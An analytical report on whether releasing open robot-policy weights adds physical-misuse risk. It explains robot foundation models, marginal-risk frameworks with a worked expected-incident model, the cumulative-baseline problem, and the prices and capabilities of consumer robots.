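# Marginal physical-misuse risk of open robot policy weights

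## Open robot policies and the claim that they add little danger

A robot policy is a trained model that maps what a robot senses, and usually an instruction in ordinary language, to the robot's next movements. For decades engineers built such models for one job on one machine, such as climbing stairs or sorting parts. Since about 2023, companies and university laboratories have trained general policies, which accept many different instructions and which other people can retrain for other robots. Several developers publish their policies with open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set in training), run the model and train it further.

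Anyone can download open robot policy weights, including people who want to injure others or wreck property. A common argument is that this adds little danger, because the weights cannot hurt anybody without a robot, access to the victim and a good deal of engineering, and a person who has all of those can already control a robot manually. The argument may be right, but it combines separate claims about hardware, access, skill and alternatives, any of which could be false even if the others are true. It covers only deliberate harm by people, not accidents or robots that pursue aims of their own.

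### From an instruction to a movement

A robot arm beside a table might be told to "put the cup on the shelf". Cameras photograph the scene, and sensors in the arm measure the angle of each joint and how far the gripper is open. Software rescales the sensor readings to the range used in training and passes them to the model with the images and the instruction. The model outputs a short run of movements called an action chunk. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a guide to recent robot policies, defines a chunk in its glossary as $k$ consecutive actions from a single call to the model. Each action is a set of joint commands, or a small shift in the position of the robot's hand, together with a gripper setting. The policy $\pi$ takes the current observation $o_t$ and the instruction $l_t$ and returns the actions $a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+k-1}$.

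The robot's motor controllers then carry out the chunk. One chunk might bring the hand to the cup, and the next might close the gripper and lift. Between chunks, the cameras photograph the scene again and the policy makes a new prediction, so the movements change if somebody has moved the cup. Chunks are short. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), the report on an open model of that name, its policy predicts 2.13 seconds of motion per call, and π0.5, an older open policy, predicts one second.

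A policy can run on a computer that is separate from the robot. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes a 16-billion-parameter policy that runs on a workstation next to the arm. The robot streams its camera images to the workstation over the network and gets action chunks back. A smaller 4-billion-parameter version runs on a computer aboard the robot, produces 32 actions per call and controls the robot at 15 steps a second.

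Most of the general policies now in circulation belong to one of two families, which differ in the model that developers start from.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a vision-language model, which has learned from huge numbers of images and texts to give written answers about what a picture shows. Developers add a part that outputs actions and train the result on recordings of robots at work. *GR00T N1* (2025) introduced an open VLA for humanoid robots that has two modules. The first interprets the camera images and the instruction, and the second generates the motor actions in real time. The vision-language model supplies much general knowledge, such as what counts as a cup, but it was not trained to predict what happens to a cup when a gripper closes on it. The VLA has to learn that from robot recordings, which are scarce.

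A world-action model starts from a video model instead, and predicts future images of the scene together with the actions. For the cup, it would output a few frames of the cup rising towards the shelf, plus the joint commands that should produce that motion. Some of these models predict the video first and then infer which movements would lead from one frame to the next, while others produce both at once. NVIDIA's guide also includes policies that use a video model's internal representation without generating images.

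Models that predict video are attractive because the world has far more video than robot recordings. How much this helps is less settled than the marketing suggests. NVIDIA's product post lists better behaviour in unfamiliar scenes and faster adaptation to new robots as practical benefits, while the longer guide calls much the same claims hypotheses that still lack clean matched comparisons. Predicting video also takes computing time. Black Forest Labs found that Cosmos 3 Nano, a world-action model, needed about 4.7 times as much processing as π0.5 for each second of robot motion on the same data-centre chip.

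Legged robots usually also need a low-level walking controller, a much smaller policy that keeps the robot upright on rough ground. It takes joint angles, the tilt of the body and a desired speed and direction, and returns new joint targets many times a second. It does not take instructions in words or choose where the robot goes. A person with a joystick, a fixed program or a VLA has to supply the direction, so a humanoid that carries the cup across a room may be running two policies at once.

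Robots can also work without a general policy. In remote control, or teleoperation, a person watches through the robot's cameras and steers it in real time. In scripted control, a programmer sets the motions in advance and the robot repeats them with little or no adaptation to the scene. For example, a script can put cups on a shelf as long as each cup starts in the same spot. In a newer approach, a general AI model controls the robot by writing and running code.

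### What a weight release contains

The release of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, is a fair sample of what developers publish. Physical Intelligence, the company that trained it, lists four things in the package:

- the weights of the base model and the code to run it;
- several versions with further training for a few simple tasks on a few widely available robot platforms;
- example code for running the model on real and simulated robots;
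- code for fine-tuning, meaning further training of the released weights on the user's own task and robot.

The company expects users mainly to fine-tune the model with small to medium amounts of data from their own machines. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing AI models, likewise says in *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* that the successor is intended as a base model for fine-tuning.

A download does not include a robot, cameras, the calibration measurements that relate a camera's picture to the arm's position, or recordings of the user's task in the user's room. Even small omissions matter, because a policy works internally with scaled numbers that a separate file of statistics converts into one particular robot's joint movements. With the wrong file, the same output produces a different motion. *DW05 Base*, the model card of another open world-action model, warns that the weights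 will not work as a ready-made policy on a common test suite without matching preprocessing and normalization statistics. Physical Intelligence's *openpi*, the notes that accompany its code, states that the company developed π0 for its own robots and does not expect every attempt to adapt it to succeed, and tells users that the model "may or may not work for you".

Some developers publish more than trained weights. NVIDIA released the weights for Cosmos 3, the model family behind the 16-billion-parameter policy, along with the base model, datasets, training recipe, evaluation tools and serving software, under a licence that allows commercial use. Each new type of robot still requires its own training run.

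Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. A downloaded copy runs on the user's computer with no connection to the developer, and the user can pass it on. For example, Physical Intelligence published the π0.5 weights in a single software format, so another user converted them to a different one and posted the result under a separate account, as *pi0.5 base* explains. This was ordinary and proper, but if Physical Intelligence deleted its own files, that copy would remain, as would every private download. Changing the licence would not stop existing copies from working either, because the new terms would apply only to later versions.

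### Current releases

The largest recent example is Praxis-1, which the video-generation company Runway announced in September 2026. Before its release, three robot makers tested it with Runway on a legged humanoid, a six-axis industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) gives the purpose of the testing as "both efficacy and safety". Runway made the model available for anyone to download on 11 November. *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (Runway, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts video and actions together. The weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the model are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. The model runs on data-centre chips, a single high-end graphics card or a computer aboard the robot.

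Runway's reason for building Praxis-1 on the pretraining behind its video generators bears on how fast such models could improve. In the company's tests, a policy pretrained on ordinary web video and then fine-tuned had an average final error of 16.1 centimetres when placing objects. The error was 16.0 centimetres when video of remotely controlled robots replaced the web video. Runway concludes that the amount of general video a model can train on becomes the limit on a capable policy. Sixteen centimetres is a large error for placing a cup on a shelf, so the comparison is better evidence about the two sources of data than about precision.

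After fine-tuning for a Google robot that was not in its training data, Praxis-1 succeeded in 80.0% of attempts on a simulated test, compared with 52.4% for the robot's original policy. Runway ranks Praxis-1 ahead of the other open models on RoboLab-120, a broader simulated benchmark of handling tasks. The scores below for Praxis-1, FLUX 3 Action, Cosmos 3 Nano and π0.5 come from Runway. The GR00T N1.6 score and all model sizes except Praxis-1's come from Black Forest Labs.

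| Open model | Developer | Type | Parameters | Success on RoboLab-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | Runway | world-action model | 27 billion | 46.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | Black Forest Labs | world-action model | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano (policy version) | NVIDIA | world-action model | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | NVIDIA | VLA | 3 billion | 7.2% |

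Even the best open policy in the table fails more often than it succeeds. Larger models do not always rank higher, since FLUX 3 Action beats one more than twice its size. Open releases cover humanoids as well as arms. One humanoid model is NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T N1.7*, the successor to the last model in the table, and its early-access version comes with a licence for commercial production.

### The argument in numbered premises

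The case that releases like these add little danger runs as follows.

1. Physical harm needs a robot that is capable of causing it. Weights alone move nothing.
2. The robot must reach the target. It has to be where the person or the property is, or be able to get there.
3. Someone must adapt the policy to that robot and that task, which takes data, skill and time.
4. Remote control and scripted control already offer the same harms to anyone who has the robot, the access and the skill.
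5. So releasing the weights adds little danger.

Premises 1 to 3 list what an attacker needs besides the download. They show that the weights are not enough, but they do not establish the conclusion, because someone might already have a robot, access and skill and lack only the weights. Premise 4 covers that person, who could have used a joystick instead. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, and especially on the word "same" in it. A person at a joystick normally steers one robot at a time and needs a working connection, whereas a policy might have neither limit. Whether open policies can do harm that a joystick or a script cannot is an empirical question.

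The claim that open robot policies add little danger is about what writers on AI policy call marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. The claim can be true even if robots are dangerous, for example if attackers already used remotely controlled machines all the time and open policies gave them nothing extra. It can also be true this year and become false later, since hardware prices, the amount of data a new robot needs and the reliability of policies all change.

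### Palma: the bottlenecks are physical

Steven Palma of Hugging Face (2026) gives the clearest public defence of openness in *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe*. Hugging Face maintains LeRobot, an open library of robot-learning software that developers can use to run Praxis-1 and π0.5, among others, so Palma is defending his own company's work. He wrote the essay in June 2026 to address whether making robotics more accessible also helps people with bad intentions, a question he says comes up at almost every robotics conference.

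Palma's first argument is close to premise 1. He writes that publishing code is not the same as distributing robots, because software arrives in seconds while hardware has lead times of months, and nobody can download actuators, batteries, supply chains or industrial expertise. Open research, he argues, does not make the hard parts of building a sophisticated machine any easier. His mention of industrial expertise is also relevant to premise 3, but his case rests on the difficulty of getting the machine, and he does not discuss how much work it takes to adapt a policy to a robot that someone has bought. He also does not address premise 2, or remote and scripted control.

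He then turns to biology, where he says biosecurity researchers concluded years ago that the most effective controls on dangerous work are screening and logging orders at gene synthesis companies, and that restricting publication does less. He generalizes that when a technology has a real-world chokepoint, safety policy belongs there, and that restricting information further upstream mostly hinders people trying to study the problem.

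Palma devotes the rest of the essay to the harms of secrecy. He argues that when development is open, researchers can audit a system, universities can test a company's claims and regulators can see what they are regulating. When it is closed, they have only the developer's own reports, and he writes that self-reporting has a poor track record. He cites the precedent of cryptography, where ciphers whose designers published them and invited attacks won out over secret ones. He worries more about homes, farms and hospitals full of robots that nobody outside a few corporations can inspect, that all depend on a central service that might fail or change its terms, and that all send what their cameras record to company databases. He adds that malicious people do not wait for permission to experiment, so secrecy hinders auditors and teachers most.

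These benefits are separate from the claim that release adds little danger. Whether release helps attackers does not determine how much outside scrutiny is worth. Palma combines the two because he asks whether openness makes the world safer on balance. He also covers more than weights, since LeRobot publishes datasets, training software and hardware reference designs too.

He supports the general case with a timeline of technologies whose openness people once expected to cause disaster, sorted by how the prediction turned out. He calls the timeline non-exhaustive, and a hand-picked list cannot show how often such fears come true. He rejects secrecy as the default but supports existing rules, writing that export controls, policies on dual-use research and weapons treaties already apply to robotics and should.

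### Righetti and Boulanin: models are becoming "misuse-ready"

The most direct challenge comes from Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, who directs a programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which studies arms and conflict. Although both want robotics to stay open, they argue in *Is Open Robotics Innovation a Threat to International Peace and Security?* (2025) that openness lowers barriers for states and armed groups as well as for students, and that robotics has almost no guidance on what to do about it.

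Righetti and Boulanin's evidence is mostly about software that engineers wrote by hand. Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, an open flight-control program, in drones that destroy themselves on impact. The Islamic State combined commercial drones with open ground-control software. ROS, an open toolkit that began as a civilian project, now has a military branch. Righetti and Boulanin note that military use is not automatically misuse, but they take the examples to show that open work gets used in ways its creators never intended.

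They say little about learned models. They write that as open models become more general and work across different robot bodies and sensors, they also become more "misuse-ready", because less engineering separates the download from a harmful use. If so, premise 3 weakens with each generation of models. They don't measure how much engineering a general policy saves. Elsewhere in the article, they concede that even people with technical expertise can find it difficult to reuse data and algorithms that lack proper testing and documentation. They also use examples to rank risks by type of robot. They worry more about open drone software than about an open surgical robot, because drones are easier to misuse directly and, being mobile, can do harm on a larger scale.

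Their other central claim is that improvised mobile weapons, which can be built from open designs and ordinary commercial parts, are within reach of "any motivated individual or group", whereas only a few well-resourced actors can produce nuclear or biological weapons. This contradicts the view that hardware is a bottleneck, at least for simple machines, though Palma has sophisticated ones in mind. But the claim could also support the argument that open policies add little danger, since a new release might add less harm if people can already build such weapons with existing parts and software.

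Righetti and Boulanin do not call for closing research, which they write would be "a very damaging response" if done unilaterally or indiscriminately. They treat openness as a continuum between full release and none, along which a developer could release a model in stages, give access only to people who have identified themselves, publish a version with reduced capabilities, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses. The developer would choose among these options by weighing the likelihood and severity of misuse against the benefits of release.

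They propose four lines of work for the field:

- teaching roboticists about dual-use risk within core engineering courses;
- rewarding risk assessment, through funding conditions, journals and prizes;
- moderating the spread of high-risk material, for example by screening papers or gating some code repositories;
- agreeing on red lines, which licences could then enforce.

For open weights, a gate is considerably stronger than a licence because it applies before the download. A licence gives a developer grounds to sue a violator or withhold updates, but the weights the violator already has keep working. Righetti and Boulanin also want professional bodies to keep a systematic record of real cases of misuse, so that later assessments can count them.

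Palma and his critics draw different lessons from gene synthesis. Palma emphasizes that the check happens at the company that makes the physical product. Righetti and Boulanin focus on having customers identify themselves and state what they intend to do, and they would move this check to the sites that host risky code and data. Palma's approach depends on a seller that attackers cannot avoid, and there may be none if the parts for a harmful robot are sold in ordinary shops.

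## What marginal risk means and how to calculate it

Marginal risk, the difference that a release makes to expected harm, can be written as

$$\text{marginal risk} = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

Expected harm weights the severity of each possible harm by its probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, similarly defines risk in its glossary as the combination of probability and severity. The difference a release makes to expected harm can be zero, or negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

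If people already cause 50 incidents a year with remotely controlled robots and a release raises that to 51, the total risk is 51 incidents a year and the marginal risk is one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If deliberate attacks with robots are rare, a release could double their number and still add little harm.

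Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use "marginal" for the extra risk that society faces because of open models, relative to a reference point such as older technology or closed models. That extra risk can be very large. They had to explain that they meant only a comparison, because some readers thought they were calling the risk low.

Accidents, such as a warehouse robot crushing someone's hand because its policy misjudged a distance, need a separate calculation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that accident risks probably grow with the number of people exposed to a model. An attacker who already has a joystick may gain nothing from an open policy, but ten thousand honest users who install it each bring some chance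 of an accident. The existence of joysticks therefore doesn't address worries about accidents. It also doesn't address concerns such as mass surveillance and economic disruption, which *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and Barez, 2025) lists alongside malicious physical harm.

### The 2024 framework, applied to robots

Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling, a method from computer security, into six steps for assessing the misuse of open models. They had language and image models in mind, so the steps need some changes to apply to robots.

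The analyst first defines the threat by specifying the misuse, who would carry it out, how they would do it and what resources they have. "Someone attacks people with a robot" is too vague to assess. An employee who wrecks stock with a warehouse arm already has the machine and the access, while an armed group that wants to use legged robots has to acquire both.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential misusers of general AI models into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. It adds that these groups interact, because a capable team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else. The robotics equivalent would be a team retraining a policy for a popular robot and sharing its version. Under premise 3 of the argument, someone must adapt the policy, but that person need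 not be the attacker.

The next step is to estimate the risk that exists without open models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which deals with language models, describes first estimating every factor in a scenario without AI, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. Roboticists lack a systematic record of misuse, which is why Righetti and Boulanin want professional bodies to keep one.

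The analyst then lists existing defences, such as spam filters against email fraud. Defences against robot misuse include locked doors, guards, emergency stops and the criminal law, all of which work the same way whether a person or a policy controls the robot.

The next step in the framework is to look for evidence that open models add risk. A language model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds none beyond what Wikipedia already poses. For a robot policy, the relevant evidence would compare it with a joystick or a script on the same kind of task. Robotics papers don't always make this comparison. *NS-VLA* (2026), which presents a policy for handling objects, answers "N/A" to a checklist question about safeguards, saying that such a policy poses no high risk of misuse. That may well be true of a policy fine-tuned on simulated tasks, but the answer doesn't identify a threat or an alternative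 to compare the policy with.

The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend against any new risk. Cutting the radio link stops a remotely controlled machine but may not stop one that runs its policy on board, so a defence that works today might need replacing. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast policies will improve and what they will cost to run.

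Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases, and the contrast between them matters for robots. They rated the marginal risk of open models for automatically finding software flaws as low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They were judging the situation in early 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. For sexual images of real people altered without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk, even though Photoshop had long made such images possible, because once someone shares a model fine-tuned for the purpose, people without editing skills can produce them easily.

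People could already use Photoshop to do the same harm as image models, but image models still added risk because Photoshop took skill that most people lacked. The joystick is roughly the equivalent manual method for robots. Open robot policies would add risk in the same way if they took less skill to use than a joystick, but at present they may well take more.

Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the framework as a rule for deciding whether to release a model. It does not provide a way to weigh risks against the benefits of openness, and it covers only threats that someone has already identified.

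### The comparisons in the NTIA report

An assessment can change completely with the choice of alternatives on the "no release" side. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, published NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which counts a risk as marginal only if it passes three comparisons:

- **Open against closed weights.** The risk must be greater than it would be if the developer kept the same kind of model closed. For robots, the alternative is a policy that runs only on the developer's servers.
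- **Large AI models against other technology.** The risk must exceed what people can do with non-AI tools or lesser models. For robots, this means joysticks, scripts and smaller policies.
- **Future weights against weights already public.** The risk must exceed what existing downloads allow. A new robot policy would have to add something to Praxis-1 or π0.5.

Requiring all three makes the test strict. A policy that easily outperforms a joystick but only matches an earlier open policy would add no marginal risk. However, NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

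The report's scope fits robots badly because it excludes models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. That cutoff would leave out FLUX 3 Action, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, though NTIA conceded that size may not correspond to performance.

Its discussion of chemical and biological weapons is closer to the robot debate. NTIA observed that design information may not be the highest barrier, since somebody still needs expertise and laboratory equipment to produce the agent. Premises 1 to 3 use the same reasoning, but NTIA did not treat it as settling the matter. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and it recommended monitoring. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open over closed models as unclear.

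### A simple model

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. Let $N$ be the number of attempts in some period, $h$ the chance of obtaining a suitable robot, $a$ the chance of reaching the target with it, and $c$ the chance that the best available control method works. Then

$$\text{expected incidents} = N \times h \times a \times c$$

The factors $h$ and $a$ correspond to premises 1 and 2. Premise 3, the engineering work, is part of $c$, because a policy that nobody manages to adapt does not work. Premise 4 is a claim about which method is best. If existing methods succeed with probability $c_0$ and the open policy with probability $p$, an attacker who picks the better one succeeds with probability $\max(c_0, p)$. If nothing else changes, the release adds

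$$N \times h \times a \times \left(\max(c_0, p) - c_0\right)$$

incidents. Multiplying by the average harm per incident turns this into marginal risk. A release therefore matters only if it raises $h$, $a$ or $c$, the number of attempts, or the harm that each incident does.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 attempts, each with a 0.05 chance of obtaining the hardware, a 0.3 chance of access and a 0.6 chance that the best existing method works. That gives $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ incidents without any release. The table shows what an open policy adds at two levels of success, and what happens if robots become ten times easier to obtain.

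| Chance of obtaining a robot | Open policy works | Incidents without release | Incidents with release | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 36% of the time | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 90% of the time | 9 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

Scarce hardware reduces the added harm but does not eliminate it. When the chance of obtaining a robot rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the contribution of the 90% policy also rises tenfold, from 0.45 incidents to 4.5. Premises 1 and 2 can therefore support the conclusion that a release adds *little* danger as long as the barriers are high, but not that it adds none.

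The existing method, by contrast, cancels the marginal risk of the 36% policy completely, however common robots become, and would do the same for a policy that works 59% of the time. Above 60%, it no longer cancels all of the risk. A policy that works 70% of the time adds 0.15 incidents when hardware is scarce. Open policies could thus improve for years without adding to this kind of risk, then start adding to it with the next improvement. A good safety record during those years would be weak evidence about the risk from later policies.

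### Where the model is too simple

Multiplying the factors is correct only if each one is the right conditional probability. The example uses 0.3 for access, but people who have a robot may be unusually likely to have access, for example because they work in a warehouse. If access is 0.9 among people with a robot, the 90% policy adds 1.35 incidents instead of 0.45. The policy can also change the other factors. For example, if it works on a cheaper arm than existing methods need, more machines are suitable and $h$ goes up.

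A more serious problem is that misusers do not all have the same alternatives. If 75 of the 100 people are skilled and succeed 76% of the time with existing methods, while the other 25 succeed 12% of the time, the average is still 0.6. A policy that works 36% of the time does not help the skilled group, but it triples the others' chance of success and adds $25 \times 0.05 \times 0.3 \times (0.36 - 0.12) = 0.09$ incidents. The simple formula gave zero for the same policy. Averaging over people hides those who gain most, and in this model it can understate the added risk but never overstate it.

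*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a more careful approach. It models separate scenarios for attackers of different ability, such as phishing by one group and ransomware against small companies by another. It also uses a Bayesian network, a model in which the chance of one event can depend on the outcome of others. The same approach would suit robot misuse, although every extra link between events needs an estimate and there is little data to support one.

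The formula also assumes that attackers know about the best method and use it. Williams and colleagues examined a similar assumption in the argument that an AI company does no harm by weakening its safeguards if a rival's riskier model is already available. That argument holds only if attackers know of the riskier model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. The last is especially doubtful for robots, since a person could steer a machine to a place and let a policy handle the objects there. If the combination works 75% of the time, it adds 0.225 incidents in the scarce-hardware example, even when the policy alone works only 36% of the time.

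Incidents also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a policy lets one person run several robots at once, so that a successful attack does four times the damage. An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible might then prefer a 36% chance of the larger attack to a 60% chance of the smaller one, because the expected harm per attempt is $0.36 \times 4 = 1.44$ units instead of 0.6. Total expected harm would rise from 0.9 units to 2.16, even though the number of incidents would fall. The number of attempts could also change if a policy attracts people who would never have tried with a joystick.

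Most of these corrections raise the estimate, but the formula also leaves out things that would lower it. Attackers may misjudge an unreliable policy and use it when a joystick would have worked better, and defenders can respond. The formula is useful mainly for locating disagreements. For example, the claims that robots are scarce and that policies are improving fast concern different factors, and both could be true.

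### The moving baseline

If a developer publishes the policy that works 90% of the time, 90% becomes the success rate of the best existing method. A second developer with an equally good policy can then truthfully report that its release adds no marginal risk. The success rate could also rise gradually from 60% to 90% over ten releases, each adding three percentage points. With scarce hardware, each release would add 0.045 incidents compared with the one before, which any developer might consider negligible, but together the ten would add 0.45.

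The main objection to using marginal risk to guide policy is that small increases can compound into a large one even if each looks acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges this problem, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to a frog in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open release against the developer's previous open release, calling this a "slippery slope".

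The pattern already appears in robotics. *OnlyAct* (2026) introduces a model that predicts video from actions, trained on robot, game and human footage. In response to the checklist question about safeguards, the paper describes the model's misuse risk as "comparable" to that of AdaWorld, the earlier model it builds on. If so, the release adds almost no risk relative to AdaWorld, but the comparison doesn't show how risky AdaWorld was.

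Larger companies reason similarly. Before OpenAI released its open language model gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls this standard "a moving target" and argues for shared thresholds instead. OpenAI's testing was much more thorough than a checklist item, but the result still depended on what other companies had already released.

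The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes the objection most forcefully. It argues that a developer of AI that might cause human extinction can make any increase in risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% in a month add 10% in total. A reader replied that such risks do not simply add up. In the reader's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and the first such system does so nine times out of ten. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points because catastrophe was already so likely. The blogger accepted the correction and noted that risks from similar technology are also correlated.

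The correction applies only partly to robots. Misuse would consist of many separate incidents, so the total would not level off as it would with a single catastrophe. But the risks from equally good policies overlap, because an attacker needs only one of them.

The reader's example also shows why a small marginal risk is a poor excuse. The last developer's contribution looks minor only because others went first. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that its dust made no difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

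One reply is that a moving baseline correctly answers a narrower question, namely how much harm releasing one more policy would add. If an equally capable policy is already public and nobody can recall it, withholding a second one prevents little harm, and a developer deciding what to do today needs to know that. But a low marginal risk does not show that the overall situation is acceptable.

A fixed baseline would prevent the drift. According to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account. The Forum also cautions against relying on a fixed baseline, because it can handicap a careful company while others go ahead and because the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if robots become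 cheap, incidents may rise above their 2023 level even if no developer publishes anything, and a comparison with 2023 would wrongly attribute the increase to the policies.

Reporting both comparisons seems better. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. For robots, reporting both would mean giving the gain over joysticks and scripts as well as the gain over the best open policy. In the example with ten releases, each developer would report its own 0.045 incidents and the running total, which reaches 0.45 with the last release.

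Others would look for safety outside the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points to actors such as fertilizer vendors, who control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. If total risk grows, society can tighten those controls without restricting weights. This approach resembles Palma's case for physical chokepoints, and both work only if attackers cannot avoid the sellers.

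Even an accurate running total can become outdated, because published weights stay available while conditions change. Suppose the ten releases all happen while robots are scarce, and their assessments correctly add up to 0.45 incidents. If robots then become ten times easier to obtain, the same policies account for 4.5 incidents, although nobody has released anything new. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the threshold for release. For robot policies, this review would have to cover hardware prices as well as model capabilities, and it could affect only future releases and the defences against existing ones.

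## Hardware and access to the target

The need for a robot (premise 1) and access to the target (premise 2) supports the conclusion only if suitable robots are hard to get or hard to bring within reach of the target person or property. Many robots on sale in late 2026 are simpler and much cheaper than the machines in Palma's argument.

### What robots cost and what they can do

The cheapest robots that run open policies are hobby arms. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which compared seven policies on real hardware, used the SO-101, a small, largely 3D-printable arm with five joints and a gripper. One arm cost about $150 in the United States in mid-2026. A complete station with cameras, a small computer and clamps cost $359, or $477 with two arms. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 ran on these stations, but the prices exclude the workstation that did the computing.

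Research arms cost more. TechNode's *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900* (2026) reports that the Chinese robot maker Unitree began selling an arm for research and industry in August for about $1,450. Unitree also makes inexpensive walking robots. Its four-legged Go2 costs between $1,600 and $4,500 in the versions with public prices, according to Unitree's *New Creature of Embodied AI*. Among humanoids, Unitree lists the small R1 from $4,900 and the slightly taller G1 from $13,500.

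Companies have also started to sell home robots. *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (Popa, 2026) describes a wheeled robot without fingers that folds laundry and costs $7,999. 1X's humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it to reach the first American homes at the end of 2026.

The table gives the makers' own figures. Those for NEO's body come from *1X NEO Review (2026)*, in which the blogger Mchunu (2026) summarizes 1X's data. Those for the A2, an industrial quadruped, come from Robotics 24/7's *VIDEOS*.

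| Robot | Price | Load | Reach or speed | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 hobby arm | $150 | light tabletop objects | tabletop | – |
| Unitree research arm | about $1,450 | 2 kg | 65 cm | – |
| Unitree Go2 quadruped | $1,600–4,500 | 7–8 kg | 2.5–3.7 m/s | 1–2 hours |
| Unitree A2 quadruped | not listed | 25 kg | 12.5 km per charge | 3 hours |
| Unitree R1 humanoid | from $4,900 | 2 kg per arm | – | 1 hour |
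| Unitree G1 humanoid | from $13,500 | 2–3 kg per arm | 45 cm arm span | 2 hours |
| 1X NEO humanoid | $20,000 | 8 kg per arm, 25 kg carried | 1.4 m/s walking | 4 hours |

Manufacturers' figures tend to reflect good conditions. Unitree lists the Go2 Pro's speed as 3.5 metres a second, for example, while a reseller's page, RoboStore's *Unitree Go2 Pro AI Quadruped Robot Dog*, lists a top speed of 1.7 metres a second.

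A hobby arm can knock over or spoil things on its own table, but it can't follow anyone, and a person in its way can lean back. The research arm is faster. If one joint turns at 180 degrees a second with the arm fully extended, the hand moves at about two metres a second, which could hurt somebody bending over the table or break nearby equipment. It still can't leave the table unless someone puts it on a mobile base.

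A quadruped such as the Go2 could follow and film a person, trip an adult or knock down a small child. The standard model has no hand, so it cannot pick anything up or turn a door handle. It could do the most harm by carrying something dangerous, but the attacker would also need to obtain that load, and dangerous materials have their own legal controls.

The small humanoids have weak arms and hands, and a robot that can hold only two kilograms cannot hold down an adult. Their legs are more powerful, and a 35-kilogram robot could injure someone by kicking them or falling on them. Unitree warns buyers of the R1's "immense power output" and tells them to keep their distance. NEO is the strongest humanoid in the table, and 1X also claims that it can lift 70 kilograms, which would make it far stronger than the others if it can do so in ordinary use.

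A cheap robot is therefore poorly suited to attacking an alert adult who can walk away. It is better suited to harms that take little force, such as spoiling stock, watching someone, moving a person's belongings out of reach, or hurting somebody who cannot move. An attacker would usually get access to a much stronger machine, such as an industrial arm that lifts car parts, through a job rather than by buying one.

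### Versions that run the owner's software

Some robots with low advertised prices cannot run an open policy. Unitree lets owners of the R1 and G1 install their own software only on the EDU versions, and asks buyers to contact its sales staff for the price. An MIT laboratory lists a December 2025 quote of $60,000 for a G1 EDU, more than four times the price of the basic G1. RoboStore's page lists the same restriction on installing software for the Go2 Pro.

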